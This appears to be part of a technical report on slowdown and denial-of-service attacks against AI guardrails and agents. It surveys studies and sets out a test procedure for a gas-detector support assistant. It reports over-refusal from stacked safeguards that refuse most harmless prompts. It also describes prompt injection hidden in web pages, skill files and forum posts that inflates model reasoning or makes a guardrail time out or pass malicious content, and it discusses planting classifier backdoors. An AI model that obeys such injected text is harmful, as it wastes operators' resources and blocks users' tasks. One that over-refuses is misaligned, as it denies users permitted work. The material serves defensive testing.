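In the LangGraph test where four workers took turns using one guardrail, the attacker's text reached only one worker. The other three still waited 113 to 146 seconds for their own checks, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

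How much a long safety check delays other users depends heavily on how the operator runs the guardrail. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long requests barely delay other users on a modern model server. Such servers use continuous batching, which means they work on many requests at once, one small step at a time, and admit a new request whenever another finishes. A very long request therefore occupies one place in the batch without holding up the rest.

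The test used a server that ran a small Qwen model and handled 16 requests at a time. When between half and three-quarters of the requests came from an attacker, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for the first word of an answer, and each token after that took about 7% longer. Both delays matter for a guardrail because its verdict usually comes at the end of its analysis, but together they would add well under a second to a five-second check.

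The two studies are compatible because they tested different setups. Zhou and colleagues made the workers take turns, so a long check was bound to hold up the queue, while Wang and colleagues used a server designed to prevent this. Wang and colleagues' result also assumes spare memory on the server, and they did not test guardrails specifically. Operators can still conclude that a shared guardrail should not process checks strictly one after another. Batching protects the clerk's colleagues from the delay, but not the clerk whose agent read the page, and the operator still pays for every extra token.

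### Are newer models safer?

Zhou and colleagues tested some older guardrail models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024. A revised version of *OverThink* provides newer evidence, although it concerns models that perform users' tasks, not guardrails.

Kumar and colleagues put their costly material in 90 small programming projects and gave the projects to three programming agents. They placed the material in README files, code, and skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.

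| Agent and model | Increase in reasoning tokens | Tests passed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 3.9× to 4.3× | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1× to 2.8× | 100% |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 10.1× to 12.7× | 100% |

The finished programs passed all their tests, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything. Counting only reasoning tokens understates the overhead for two of the agents, because they also wrote extra files while working on the unrelated problem. With a poisoned skill file, Claude Code's reasoning grew 2.8 times, but its other output grew 4.2 times. A tester should therefore count everything the system writes.

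In a separate comparison, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,710. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. These are total counts, not ratios to each model's normal use, so part of the difference could arise because the newer model reasons longer about everything. The bill is higher in either case. But an operator can't infer from these results how a guardrail built on a newer model would behave, because Zhou and colleagues tried OverThink's material on one guardrail and it had almost no effect.

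### OTora and the price of stopping slowdowns

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, May 2026) also slows down the agent's own model, and it includes the most detailed test of defences. The attack first leads an agent to open a page that the attacker controls. Text on that page then makes the agent reason at length during the rest of the task.

They take measurements that are also useful for testing guardrails: how often the agent opens the page, how often the text there takes effect, how long the whole task takes, how much more reasoning the agent writes, and whether it still does the task correctly. A shopping agent running on Llama 3.1 70B opened the page in 95% of cases, and the text took effect in 92% of those, so the attack succeeded about 87% of the time. The average task took 325 seconds instead of 30, and the agent wrote 9.7 times as much reasoning.

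The agent's accuracy was 95% without the attack and 96% with it. With only 50 tasks, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest loss of accuracy, but the delay is far too large to be due to chance.

In this test, the attacker had full access to the model and tuned the attack for each task. When Li, Mu and colleagues reused an attack from one task on 50 others, its success rate fell from 87% to 31%. On two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a reused attack succeeded 21% to 26% of the time. An outsider who cannot predict the task would probably succeed much less often than an attacker who can tune the attack to it.

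The first defence is a relevance filter. It scores each piece of outside content from 0 to 1 for relevance to the task and discards anything below a threshold.

| Relevance threshold | Attack success | Average delay | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 325 s | 95% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 290 s | 89% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 255 s | 81% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 205 s | 64% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 135 s | 41% |

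The strictest filter setting cuts the attack's success from 87% to 22%, but it also cuts accuracy on normal tasks from 95% to 41%. The attacker writes the text to look relevant, so a filter strict enough to remove it also removes much of what the agent needs.

The strictest filter is a poor choice when attacks are rare. If an agent handles 1,000 normal tasks and ten that encounter the attack, the filter would prevent six or seven long delays but cause about 540 additional failures on normal tasks. Since the attack only delayed tasks, an operator who chose this setting would harm availability far more than the attacker.

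The second defence monitors the agent as it runs. Li, Mu and colleagues measured the average number of reasoning tokens the agent normally writes per turn, then stopped any task in which a turn exceeded that average by a set number of standard deviations.

| Limit above the average | Attack success | Normal tasks completed | Increase in reasoning when the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87% | 100% | 9.7× |
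| 3 standard deviations | 80% | 93% | 9.6× |
| 2 standard deviations | 70% | 84% | 9.4× |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 58% | 72% | 9.2× |
| 1 standard deviation | 38% | 55% | 8.5× |

With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, the monitor reduced the attack's success rate to 58% but also stopped 28% of normal tasks. The attacks that got through caused almost as much extra reasoning as before, because they spread it over many turns and no single turn looked unusual. A limit on total reasoning per task might catch these attacks, but it could also stop legitimate long tasks.

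A limit on each turn also gives a normal task many chances to fail. If 2% of normal turns exceed the limit and turns are independent, about 18% of ten-turn tasks will hit it at least once. An operator who calibrated the monitor on single turns would underestimate how many tasks it stops.

The success rates in both tables also overstate how well the defences serve the user. Li, Mu and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the agent stops early, because their attacker wants to waste computing while the task continues. But if the monitor cancels the clerk's order, the clerk still doesn't get the gas detector. Stopping the task limits the bill, but the order goes through only if the system can recover, for example by discarding the suspicious page and trying again.

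Both defences use a fixed threshold, and Li, Mu and colleagues tested them on one model and one type of agent. Kumar and colleagues suggest a more flexible limit, based on the system's estimate, from the user's question alone, of how much reasoning the task needs. An attacker who controls only a web page could not raise that limit. A guardrail checking an order for two gas detectors would get a short limit before reading the supplier's page. It would also need a rule for what to do if it reaches the limit without a verdict.

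## Timeouts, fallbacks and stacked filters

When a guardrail reaches its limit without returning a verdict, the program that called it needs a rule for handling the waiting action. A poor rule can turn a delay of a few seconds into a failed task, even if no one attacked the system.

### What the program does without a usable verdict

The calling program follows roughly the same steps for every action:

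1. It sends the proposed action and its context to the guardrail and starts a timer.
2. It waits for a reply until the verdict deadline.
3. It looks for a verdict in the reply.
4. If it finds one, it allows or blocks the action. Otherwise it tries again or applies a fallback rule, usually to fail open or fail closed.

Suppose the clerk's agent is about to submit the order for two gas detectors, and the guardrail has 30 seconds to return a verdict. If it takes 31 seconds, the program has already applied its fallback rule, so a correct "allow" arrives too late to help. Unless the program cancels the request, the guardrail model may keep writing after the deadline, and the operator pays for an analysis that nobody uses.

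A truncated reply is harder to recognise. Because a reasoning guardrail's verdict comes last, a limit on output length can cut it off. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem in ShieldAgent, the desktop guardrail whose checks hit a 4,096-token cap. The parser, the code that extracts the verdict, looks for a marked answer. In a fail-closed setup, it returns "unsafe" if the marker is missing, so the program blocks an action the guardrail never judged unsafe. If the log records only the parser's result, the operator sees what looks like an ordinary safety block and may never suspect the output limit.

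A malformed reply is complete but not in the expected format. WebGuard, for example, has to return one of three risk levels in a structured record. If a bracket is missing, a strict parser may find no verdict even though the analysis is correct. A more lenient parser that searches for the word "safe" would also accept "not safe".

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate that checks agents' tool calls inside the core of an experimental operating system. If the model behind the gate is unavailable, the gate denies every tool call on the machine until the model recovers. Son's test suite tests this behaviour. The rule doesn't help when the model gives a readable but wrong reply. For those cases, Son relies on calibration and a separate set of fixed policies.

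A safety layer can also fail without an attacker. *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), a notice on Cloudflare's status page, describes "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection" on 27 October. Cloudflare began investigating at 16:31 UTC and marked the problem as identified three minutes later. These two updates mention no attack, give no cause and do not state whether the affected requests went through or failed, so customers would have needed to know how their own application handled a missing result.

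Intermittent failures are also easy to miss. If a detector fails on one request in five, three test requests will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

### When retries make it worse

Retrying makes sense when the cause is temporary, such as a dropped connection. It does little against injected text, because the guardrail's input still contains the same page. If the program makes three attempts of 30 seconds each, the clerk waits 90 seconds for the same failure. If the agent also attempts the whole step three times, the guardrail runs nine times and the clerk waits four and a half minutes.

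Retries can also spread a failure to other users. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test of a gateway, software that passes requests on to model providers. A simulated provider returned a temporary error to 100 agents, which all retried after the same fixed interval. Their simultaneous retries kept exceeding the provider's rate limit, so 25% of requests failed permanently after a brief fault. Those requests went to ordinary models, but a guardrail that many agents share could face the same surge.

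The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. Each agent waits longer after every failure and adds a random delay, which spreads the retries out. Pandey and Singh, who work at a gateway company, compared this method with fixed retry intervals using 100 simulated agents, and only backoff succeeded.

They also document a bug in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that could make the effect of timeouts permanent. The gateway counted requests in progress but failed to lower the count after some errors. Once the count reached its limit, the gateway rejected every new request for that access key, even though none was running. With a limit of 100, a hundred mishandled timeouts would be enough. If a guardrail's gateway had the same bug, an attacker could cause an outage that continued after the attack stopped. Testers should check that service returns once the injected text is gone.

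Ordinary load can cause timeouts too. Son's gate handles one check at a time, and each check takes about 0.36 seconds, so it completes about 2.8 per second. If 50 tool calls arrive together and each caller waits at most ten seconds, about 28 get a verdict in time. A fail-closed rule turns the other 22 into false blocks, and if those callers all retry at once, they form a new queue.

### The timeout experiment

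Zhou and colleagues tested both fallback rules in the online shop where hidden text slowed the web agent's guardrail. They ran the same ten shopping tasks under four conditions. In two of the conditions, the program waited up to 30 seconds for a verdict. If none came, it allowed the action in one condition and blocked it in the other.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average delay per step | Tokens per task | Timeouts |
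|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean shop | 5 of 10 | 1.28 s | 793 | 0 |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.28 s | 31,203 | 5 |
| Attack, timeout and allow | 6 of 10 | 22.30 s | 2,409 | 17 |
| Attack, timeout and block | 3 of 10 | 57.51 s | 5,644 | 34 |

With timeout-and-block, the program stopped 34 of 55 actions (62%). No check timed out on the clean shop, so ten tasks are enough to show that an attacker can block actions on a large scale by making checks time out.

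Ten tasks are too few to measure how many tasks the user loses. The largest gap in the table is between six completed tasks and three. Even if those three were all among the six, only three tasks changed outcome, and chance alone would move all three in the same direction one time in four. The gap between the clean shop and timeout-and-block is smaller. For 3 of 10, the 95% uncertainty range runs from about 11% to 60%. The agent also failed half the tasks on the clean shop, so an attack could cause a loss on only five.

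The researchers suggest that timeout-and-allow did best because the injected text led the guardrail to wrongly block some actions, which the timeout let through. This could explain why the agent completed six tasks under attack instead of four, but not why it completed one more than on the clean shop. That one-task difference may be chance.

The delay figures also need care, because the average delay per step with timeout-and-block was almost twice the 30-second limit. The researchers may have divided the total wait by only the 21 actions that went ahead, since 34 timeouts of 30 seconds spread over 21 actions average about 49 seconds per action. The five timeouts in the condition without a timeout presumably come from some other limit.

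Compared with the attack without a timeout, recorded tokens per task fell by 92% with timeout-and-allow and by 82% with timeout-and-block. The actual reduction may be smaller if the guardrail kept generating tokens after the program stopped waiting.

### Does every fixed timeout favour the attacker?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed timeout policy. If the system fails open, it lets actions through unreviewed, and if it fails closed, it blocks legitimate ones. They make the same argument about limits on a guardrail's output.

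This is convincing for the system they tested, which applied one default to every action and had no other fallback. But how useful each outcome is depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted to stop the shopping tasks gained nothing measurable from timeout-and-allow. An attacker who wanted a harmful action to go through would also have to make the agent propose one, which slowing the guardrail does not do by itself.

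Operators also have more than two rules to choose from, although the evidence for the alternatives is thin.

| Policy | What it does when a check fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One default for all actions | Allows or blocks everything | Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks |
| Default graded by risk | Stops risky actions and lets minor ones continue | *The Alignment Flywheel* proposes it |
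| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a failing service for a while | Pandey and Singh recommend it for failing model providers |
| Pre-authorised safe actions | Allows a short list of actions without the gate | *AuthGuard-R* describes it |
| Human review | Sends the case to a person | *The Alignment Flywheel* proposes it |
| Fallback model | Gives the request to another model | Anthropic uses one for requests that Fable 5's filters flag, not for missing verdicts |

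Grading by risk would let the clerk's agent keep reading catalogue pages while the guardrail is slow. The grade has to come from something the attacker cannot influence. In the programming-agent test, injected text raised the model's own risk ratings, so a fallback rule based on those ratings would have blocked harmless work. *AuthGuard-R* assigns risk from fixed properties such as the type of action and the area of the building, and the planning model cannot lower the grade by describing an action differently. One person must approve an ordinary trip down a corridor, and two must approve a trip into a restricted room.

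*AuthGuard-R* tested its gate only while the gate was working, so the results don't show how well the fallback rules work when it is down. Two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions in 240 attack trials, and the gate rejected all 109. In a smaller hand-built test, it also allowed all seven legitimate actions.

Risk grading is also limited because the riskiest action is often the one the user needs. The clerk's agent might be able to compare detectors but not order one. Pre-authorised actions don't solve this either. *AuthGuard-R*'s list includes stopping, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. A hospital robot that does these things is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it doesn't deliver the medicine.

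Human review can complete the task: the clerk, who knows what she asked for, could confirm the order in a few seconds. *The Alignment Flywheel* gives the example of a hospital assistant drafting a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect. If the safety check is too uncertain, or reviewers have examined too few similar cases, the assistant must withhold a definite answer or pass the case to a clinician. The paper demonstrates its software in two scenarios but acknowledges that it lacks evidence for all the intended uses.

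Reviewers can also run out of time. If each case took two minutes, reviewing the 34 timeouts in the shopping experiment would take 68 minutes. An attacker could fill the queue on purpose, and tired reviewers may start approving everything.

A circuit breaker saves users from waiting for a guardrail that is probably going to fail, and it gives an overloaded guardrail time to recover. It still needs a fallback rule for actions that arrive while the breaker is open. If the breaker counts failures across all users, one poisoned page could cause enough timeouts to trip it, and a fail-closed rule would then block everyone. Counting failures separately for each user or source would limit the damage.

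A backup guardrail should be a different kind from the one it replaces. Zhou and colleagues developed their attack text on one guardrail model, and it also slowed the others they tried, so a second reasoning guardrail would probably time out too. A classifier's output is short and gives an attacker little room to lengthen it, so a classifier could handle routine actions and leave the order to the clerk.

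The claim that the attacker always wins is therefore too strong. Any timeout causes some disruption under attack, but a system that keeps low-risk work going and asks the clerk to confirm one order should lose much less than one that blocked 62% of actions. An operator would have to test the combination under the same kind of slowdown to confirm this.

### How stacked filters add false blocks

Operators often add filters hoping that one will catch what another misses, but each filter can also add false blocks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured both effects in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a chatbot from 2023. They tested for false refusals with 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, counting every unanswered prompt, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

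| Safeguard | How it works | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model alone | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies signals from an early stage of the model's processing | 15% | 17% |
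| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies signals from a later stage | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that make refusal more likely | 39% | 86% |
| At least one safeguard, tested separately | | 60% | 90% |
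| Prediction if refusals were independent | | 81% | 97% |
| All seven together | | 83% | 99.5% |

When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 matched prompts. This is well below the 81 expected if their refusals were independent, because they refused many of the same prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. An operator who relied on the separate tests would have expected it to refuse only 60.

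In this stack, the priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator change what the model reads, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A stack of simple filters could not do this, because a prompt that every filter allows would reach the model unchanged. Operators need to test the assembled stack for false blocks whenever one part changes the input to another.

The 81% prediction also makes the parts seem to interact less badly than they do. Each safeguard's rate includes the prompts that the model refuses without any safeguard, so combining the seven rates counts those refusals seven times. If the model's own 8% counts only once and the added refusals are independent, the prediction falls to about 68%, well below the measured 83%.

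Alotaibi and Ahmed set the four filters with adjustable thresholds to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but the middle-layer probe still refused 18 percentage points more of the matched prompts than the model alone did. A threshold that blocks few everyday requests can therefore be far too strict for borderline ones.

The extra safeguards added little protection against the main attack. Without any safeguard, the attack obtained harmful output for 74% of harmful requests. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the full stack reduced it to about 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the extra safeguards also raised false refusals on the matched prompts from 26% to 83%. A different attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, so a second safeguard may be justified against some attacks.

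Vicuna is old and weakly trained to refuse, so these percentages are not estimates for current products. But a more cautious model can make false refusals worse. When the researchers put the same kinds of safeguards around Llama 2 7B, the full stack refused every harmless prompt.

### False blocks over a long task

An agent also collects false blocks as it works, because a guardrail checks each action. If each legitimate action has a probability *p* of a false block, a task has *n* actions, and errors are independent, then:

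share of tasks with at least one false block = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, its errors are independent, and a single block ends the task, it will stop 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% of legitimate tasks that take 30 actions. For tasks that take 100 actions, the figure is 63%.

Errors are often not independent, because the same suspicious word can stay in the record and trigger the guardrail repeatedly. At the same 1% rate, the share of tasks affected could range from 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few tasks, to 30%, if no task has more than one. The 26% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is near the top of that range, so it is a cautious figure for planning.

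The formula can be far off, as the shopping experiment shows. With 62% of actions blocked, a five-action task would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding every block if the blocks were independent. The agent still completed three of ten tasks, so the blocks must have clustered in some tasks or left the agent another way to finish. Recovery also makes a large difference at lower block rates. If the agent can work around half of its false blocks, the loss over 30 actions falls from 26% to 14%.

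Each extra check adds another chance of a false block. A system that scans the user's request, every tool call, every tool response and the final answer runs 62 checks on a task with 30 tool calls. If each check has a 1% chance of a false block and errors are independent, 46% of these tasks will have at least one.

Losing fewer than 1% of 30-action tasks would require a false-block rate of about one in 3,000 actions. Son's gate blocked nine of 64 harmless tool calls (14%) in one test and none of 84 in another. At the first rate, the gate would stop about 99% of 30-action tasks. The second test had far too few calls to show that the true rate is as low as one in 3,000.

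## Building denial-of-service test cases

A denial-of-service test case takes one legitimate task, makes one change that an attacker or a fault could cause, and checks whether the user still gets the right result on time. The method is easiest to follow on a single system. Suppose the company that makes the clerk's gas detectors runs a support assistant, which answers customers' questions and can book repairs and start returns. Each message goes through five steps:

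1. An input classifier scores the message together with the prompt template around it, and blocks it if the score is above a threshold.
2. A search picks the five most relevant documents from the company's manuals and its public customer forum.
3. The main model drafts an answer or proposes an action, such as booking a repair.
4. A reasoning guardrail reads the message, the documents and the draft. It has 10 seconds to return a verdict, and the program fails closed.
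5. An output filter checks the final text.

The company wants customers to have a correct answer within 30 seconds.

### The procedure

1. Map the layers and the injection channels. List every part that can stop, delay or change a result, and every place where outside text enters.
2. State the attacker's access: where the attacker can place text, what they know about the system, and what they can observe.
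3. Collect legitimate tasks, from real traffic if privacy rules allow it, and write down the correct result for each.
4. Confirm that each task succeeds unmodified, by running it five times on the unchanged system. Failures at this step go into a separate count of over-refusal and ordinary faults.
5. Add one change at a time. If the tester alters the template and the deadline in the same run, either could have caused a failure.
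6. Run matched controls, such as a neutral insertion (harmless text of the same length in the same position).
7. Record the outcome at every layer, including layers that the test did not aim at.

For the support assistant, the first step produces this map:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Layers that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer | Input classifier, main model, reasoning guardrail |
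| Prompt template | Staff with access to the settings | Input classifier, main model |
| Manuals | The company's technical writers | Main model, reasoning guardrail |
| Forum posts | Anyone with a forum account | Main model, reasoning guardrail |
| Classifier's training data | Staff who label examples, and suppliers of outside datasets | Input classifier, during training |

A forum post is an effective way to attack the reasoning guardrail, which processes the full post. It is less effective against the output filter, which receives outside text only if the main model repeats it.

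Text can also change before it reaches a layer. Zhou and colleagues found that agents in a multi-agent system removed some of the injected wording before the guardrail read it. But in one case, an agent's reformatting made the guardrail's analysis grow from 135 to 20,425 characters. Testers should therefore save the text as each layer received it, because the version in the forum post may not be the one that caused the delay.

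Testers can save time by starting with more access than a real attacker would have. If a tester who can read the guardrail's instructions cannot slow it down, an outsider with the same budget probably can't either. If the tester succeeds, they should repeat the attack without that access to find out whether it still works.

Test runs should be compared with the control runs rather than with the unmodified runs in step 4. A task that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five of those runs, but it will still fail about one later run in ten. Some tasks will therefore start to fail even if nobody attacks the system. These failures are equally likely in the control runs, which makes the comparison fair. The tester should also alternate test and control runs, because a hosted model may be slower in the afternoon than at night.

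Tests should record every layer because different failures can look the same from outside. If a customer reads "Sorry, I can't help with that", the cause could be the classifier, the main model's own refusal, a missed deadline or the output filter. For each layer, the log should include the input, verdict, time taken and token count, and whether the reply was complete. It should also show whether the search returned the document with the injected text. Otherwise, a tester can conclude that the guardrail resisted an injection that never reached it.

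### The case record

A case record contains what another tester needs to repeat the case. This case tests whether a forum post can delay the guardrail on a routine question.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The legitimate request and its correct result | "How often should I recalibrate the sensor?" The manual gives six months. |
| Layer | The part under test | Reasoning guardrail |
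| Channel | Where the added text enters | A forum post that the search returns with the manual |
| Position | Where the text sits within the channel | End of the post, which ranks third of five documents |
| Attacker access | What the attacker can write, know and observe | Has a forum account and can time answers, but cannot see the guardrail's instructions or settings |
| Test text | A reference to the wording, which the team stores elsewhere | TEST-TEXT-014, 900 characters |
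| Control | The matched harmless version | 900 characters about delivery times, at the end of the same post |
| Verdict deadline | The longest wait for the guardrail | 10 seconds |
| Expected result | What should happen if the system works | The guardrail allows the answer in time, and the customer reads "six months" within 30 seconds |
| Stop rule | When to end a run or the whole case | End a run at 20,000 guardrail tokens. End the case after three test and three control runs, at a cost of $1, or if any traffic leaves the isolated copy. |

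The tester writes down the expected result before the first run. Otherwise, they may see a vague answer, such as "check your manual", and decide afterward that it was good enough. The tester also sets the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as a result looks interesting will overcount weaknesses.

Each record also needs the version of every component and setting. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, from Mozilla.ai's documentation for a collection of guardrails, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. If a support team changes both the model and the classifier's threshold between March and June, it cannot tell from the two months' totals whether the new model is better.

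### What each family of tests detects

The first family consists of ordinary and sensitive-looking tasks with nothing added. Only this family measures over-refusal. A gas-detector company gets sensitive-looking questions every day, such as what concentration of hydrogen sulphide sets off the alarm or what to do after exposure. The suite also needs ordinary questions, because some filters block real conversations more often than prompts designed to trigger them.

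Tests with injected text check whether changing the injected words changes the verdict. They detect blocks induced by outside text, which the first family of tests cannot find because its tasks contain none. Each channel needs its own tests because text in the template can trigger the input classifier, while a forum post does not pass through that classifier but may make the main model refuse.

Slow-verdict tests can use the same channels but measure time, so they find attacks that delay the verdict but leave it correct. The team should run them both with and without the deadline. Runs with the deadline show what happens to the customer. Runs without it are needed to calculate the amplification ratio, because a guardrail that the program cuts off after 10 seconds might otherwise have run for 11 seconds or for 10 minutes. The tests should also include a few harmful requests, because in one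 of Zhou and colleagues' tests with several agents, a guardrail under sustained attack used up its output limit and then passed malicious content it would normally block.

Shared-load tests run many customers' tasks at once. They are the only way to find harm to a customer whose own request and documents contain nothing unusual. The team should compare ordinary traffic with the same traffic plus one slow session, because any load would look harmful next to an idle system. They should also repeat the test when the model server's memory is nearly full. Wang and colleagues found that long requests hardly delayed other users when memory was free, but their own attack causes severe delays by exploiting the way a server manages its memory, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a catalogue of published attacks.

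Tests with poisoned training data check how the company approves new versions of the classifier. The team trains two copies on the normal examples, adding a few deliberately mislabelled legitimate requests to one and the same number of correctly labelled examples to the other. Comparing the copies shows how a handful of bad examples in a large training set affects the classifier, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. When the team plants a backdoor, it already knows the trigger, so it tests whether the colleagues who approve new versions notice anything wrong. If they approve the copy after their usual checks, they would probably approve an attacker's version too.

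Recovery tests begin after the tester has removed the cause of the failure. They are needed because a system could do well in all the other families of tests and still stay broken for an hour after every attack. The cause may survive in a conversation history, a search index or a stored copy of a document, and a gateway may still be counting requests that ended long ago. On desktop agents, Zhou and colleagues report that text injected into one application stayed in the environment and slowed later checks on actions in other applications. The tester should try both a new conversation and the one that failed, since the new one may work while the affected customer is still locked out.

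### Injecting faults

A healthy guardrail may go weeks without timing out, so the code that handles a missing verdict can stay untested until it is needed. Fault injection makes the guardrail fail on command. The tester replaces it with a small server that accepts the same requests but follows a script. This family of tests detects mistakes in the surrounding program and needs no attack text.

Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, used this method to test Spring AI and LangChain4j, two frameworks that Java programs use to call language models. Klymenko first wrote six rules for handling failures, such as never presenting an incomplete answer as complete. The scripted server then produced 15 situations, including silence, rate limits, unreadable replies, replies that broke off early, and slow but otherwise healthy replies. Each check was usually run three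 times, and a framework passed only if it followed the rule every time.

With default settings, Spring AI passed 72 of 77 applicable checks and LangChain4j passed 47. Both returned a truncated answer as if it were complete. When the server never replied, an ordinary call took 243 seconds to fail in Spring AI and 181 seconds in LangChain4j, because each framework waited 60 seconds per attempt and retried. The checks covered model calls in general, but a reasoning guardrail is also a model. If the support assistant relied on Spring AI's defaults for its deadline, a customer could wait four minutes before a call to an unresponsive guardrail failed.

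Klymenko counted requests at the scripted server instead of relying on the frameworks' own reports. LangChain4j's monitoring showed one request when the server had received three, so an operator using it would underestimate both the load and the bill.

Klymenko also built a software layer that handles the failures, and it passed 90 of 91 checks. That score is weak evidence of the layer's general quality, because the same person wrote the rules. The layer gave up on a reply if nothing arrived within three seconds, which let it retry a server that had hung for five. In the failed check, the same limit cut off a working server that needed 8.5 seconds to begin its answer. A hung server and a slow one look identical until the first word arrives, so a test suite should include both an unresponsive guardrail and a slow but healthy one.

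The support team can script four faults for each of its three guardrails:

| Fault | What the scripted guardrail does | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Refuses the connection | Apply the fallback rule before the deadline and log that no verdict arrived |
| Late | Sends a correct "allow" after 12 seconds | Apply the fallback rule at 10 seconds and cancel the request |
| Truncated | Stops halfway through its analysis | Log an incomplete reply, separately from safety blocks |
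| Malformed | Sends a complete reply in the wrong format | Log a format error and keep to the retry limit |

The control is a scripted guardrail that works properly. If tasks also fail with the control, the fault is in the test equipment. Klymenko ran a similar check, sending 700 calls through the new layer and directly to a working model server, and all the calls succeeded.

Fault tests use a scripted server that imitates failures one request at a time, so load tests are still needed to measure how the real guardrail behaves when hundreds of requests arrive together.

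### Controls and sampling

A neutral insertion has to match the test text in topic and have a similar search rank, as well as match it in length. The support assistant's search returns five documents, so any new forum post that makes the list pushes another document out. If the test post is about sensors and the neutral post is about parking, the search will return only the test post, and the comparison will mix the effect of its wording with the effect of a missing manual. Rotating several neutral texts is safer, because a single one could contain a word that happens to trigger the filter.

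Prompt length and the position of the added text can distort results in a similar way. Both affected how often the phrases added by Zhang and colleagues caused a block. Support prompts range from "Why is it beeping?" to a pasted fault log. A tester who puts the text at the end of short prompts and in the middle of long ones can't separate the effects of length and position. Running every task once with the text in each position avoids this.

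A tester who adjusts a text until it blocks 50 particular questions has shown only that those questions can fail. The tester therefore needs held-out tasks to measure the failure rate on questions that played no part in the adjustment. An attacker may write a forum post to block a single predictable question, however. In that case the tester can hold out wordings instead, developing the post against one version of the question and scoring it against other ways customers ask the same thing.

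Adaptive tests search for new text that works against the current system, while static tests replay stored text, and the two can give very different results. When Zhou and colleagues tested a guardrail with text they had not optimised, it wrote 2,195 characters, barely more than the 1,984 it wrote for harmless input of the same length. A simple search raised this to 7,220 and their full method to 59,182, with the same running time for all methods. A team that tried only the unoptimised text would have concluded that the guardrail was safe.

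Those numbers also show why every result should be reported with its search budget. "We could not block it" means little without the number of attempts. A team comparing two versions should use the same budget for both, or the version it attacked more will look weaker. The budget should also take into account what an attacker could afford. Zhou and colleagues estimate that each additional variant of their text for programming agents costs between 7 and 46 cents, so an ordinary criminal could easily afford a few hundred attempts.

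Static tests are still useful because they take little effort to run and show whether a repair has held. However, they can also pass when the vendor has blocked one exact wording without fixing the weakness. For example, a filter that deleted Anthropic's old test string would have stopped that string but left the weakness in place. A sensible schedule is to replay the static tests at every release and search for new attacks whenever someone replaces a guardrail, changes its instructions or opens a new channel.

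### A suite for the support assistant

The support team collects 240 candidate tasks and runs each one five times. It then draws 200 from those that succeeded every time and splits them at random within each group.

| Group | For developing test text | Held out for scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that the manuals answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Repairs, orders and returns | 15 | 45 | 60 |
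| Sensitive-looking questions about gases and exposure | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| All tasks | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Dropping the failed candidates leaves only the sensitive-looking questions that the filters already let through, and these may be harder to block than the average question of that kind. The team should therefore publish the number of failed candidates with the other results.

The runs then divide as follows:

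| Family | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified tasks | 240 candidates × 5 runs | 1,200 |
| Injected text | 150 held-out tasks × 2 channels × test and neutral text × 3 positions | 1,800 |
| Slow verdicts | 60 tasks × test and neutral text × deadline on and off × 3 runs | 720 |
| Shared load | 60 tasks × 4 conditions × 3 runs | 720 |
| Injected faults | 20 tasks × 3 guardrails × 4 faults × 3 runs, plus 60 control runs | 780 |
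| Poisoned training data | 150 held-out tasks × 2 copies of the classifier | 300 |
| Recovery | 20 tasks × 4 causes × 3 times after removal | 240 |
| Total | | 5,760 |

The two channels for injected text are the prompt template and the forum. The four load conditions are an idle system, ordinary traffic, ordinary traffic with one slow session, and ordinary traffic with the server's memory nearly full. To test recovery, the team tries each task immediately after removing the cause, after five minutes, and after an hour.

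Fault tests need few tasks because the program mostly handles a missing verdict the same way whatever the customer asked. Injected-text tests need many more because the text's effect depends on the question. If the text blocks none of 150 tasks in a given position, the true block rate could still be as high as 2%. If it blocks none of 45, the rate could be as high as about 6%.

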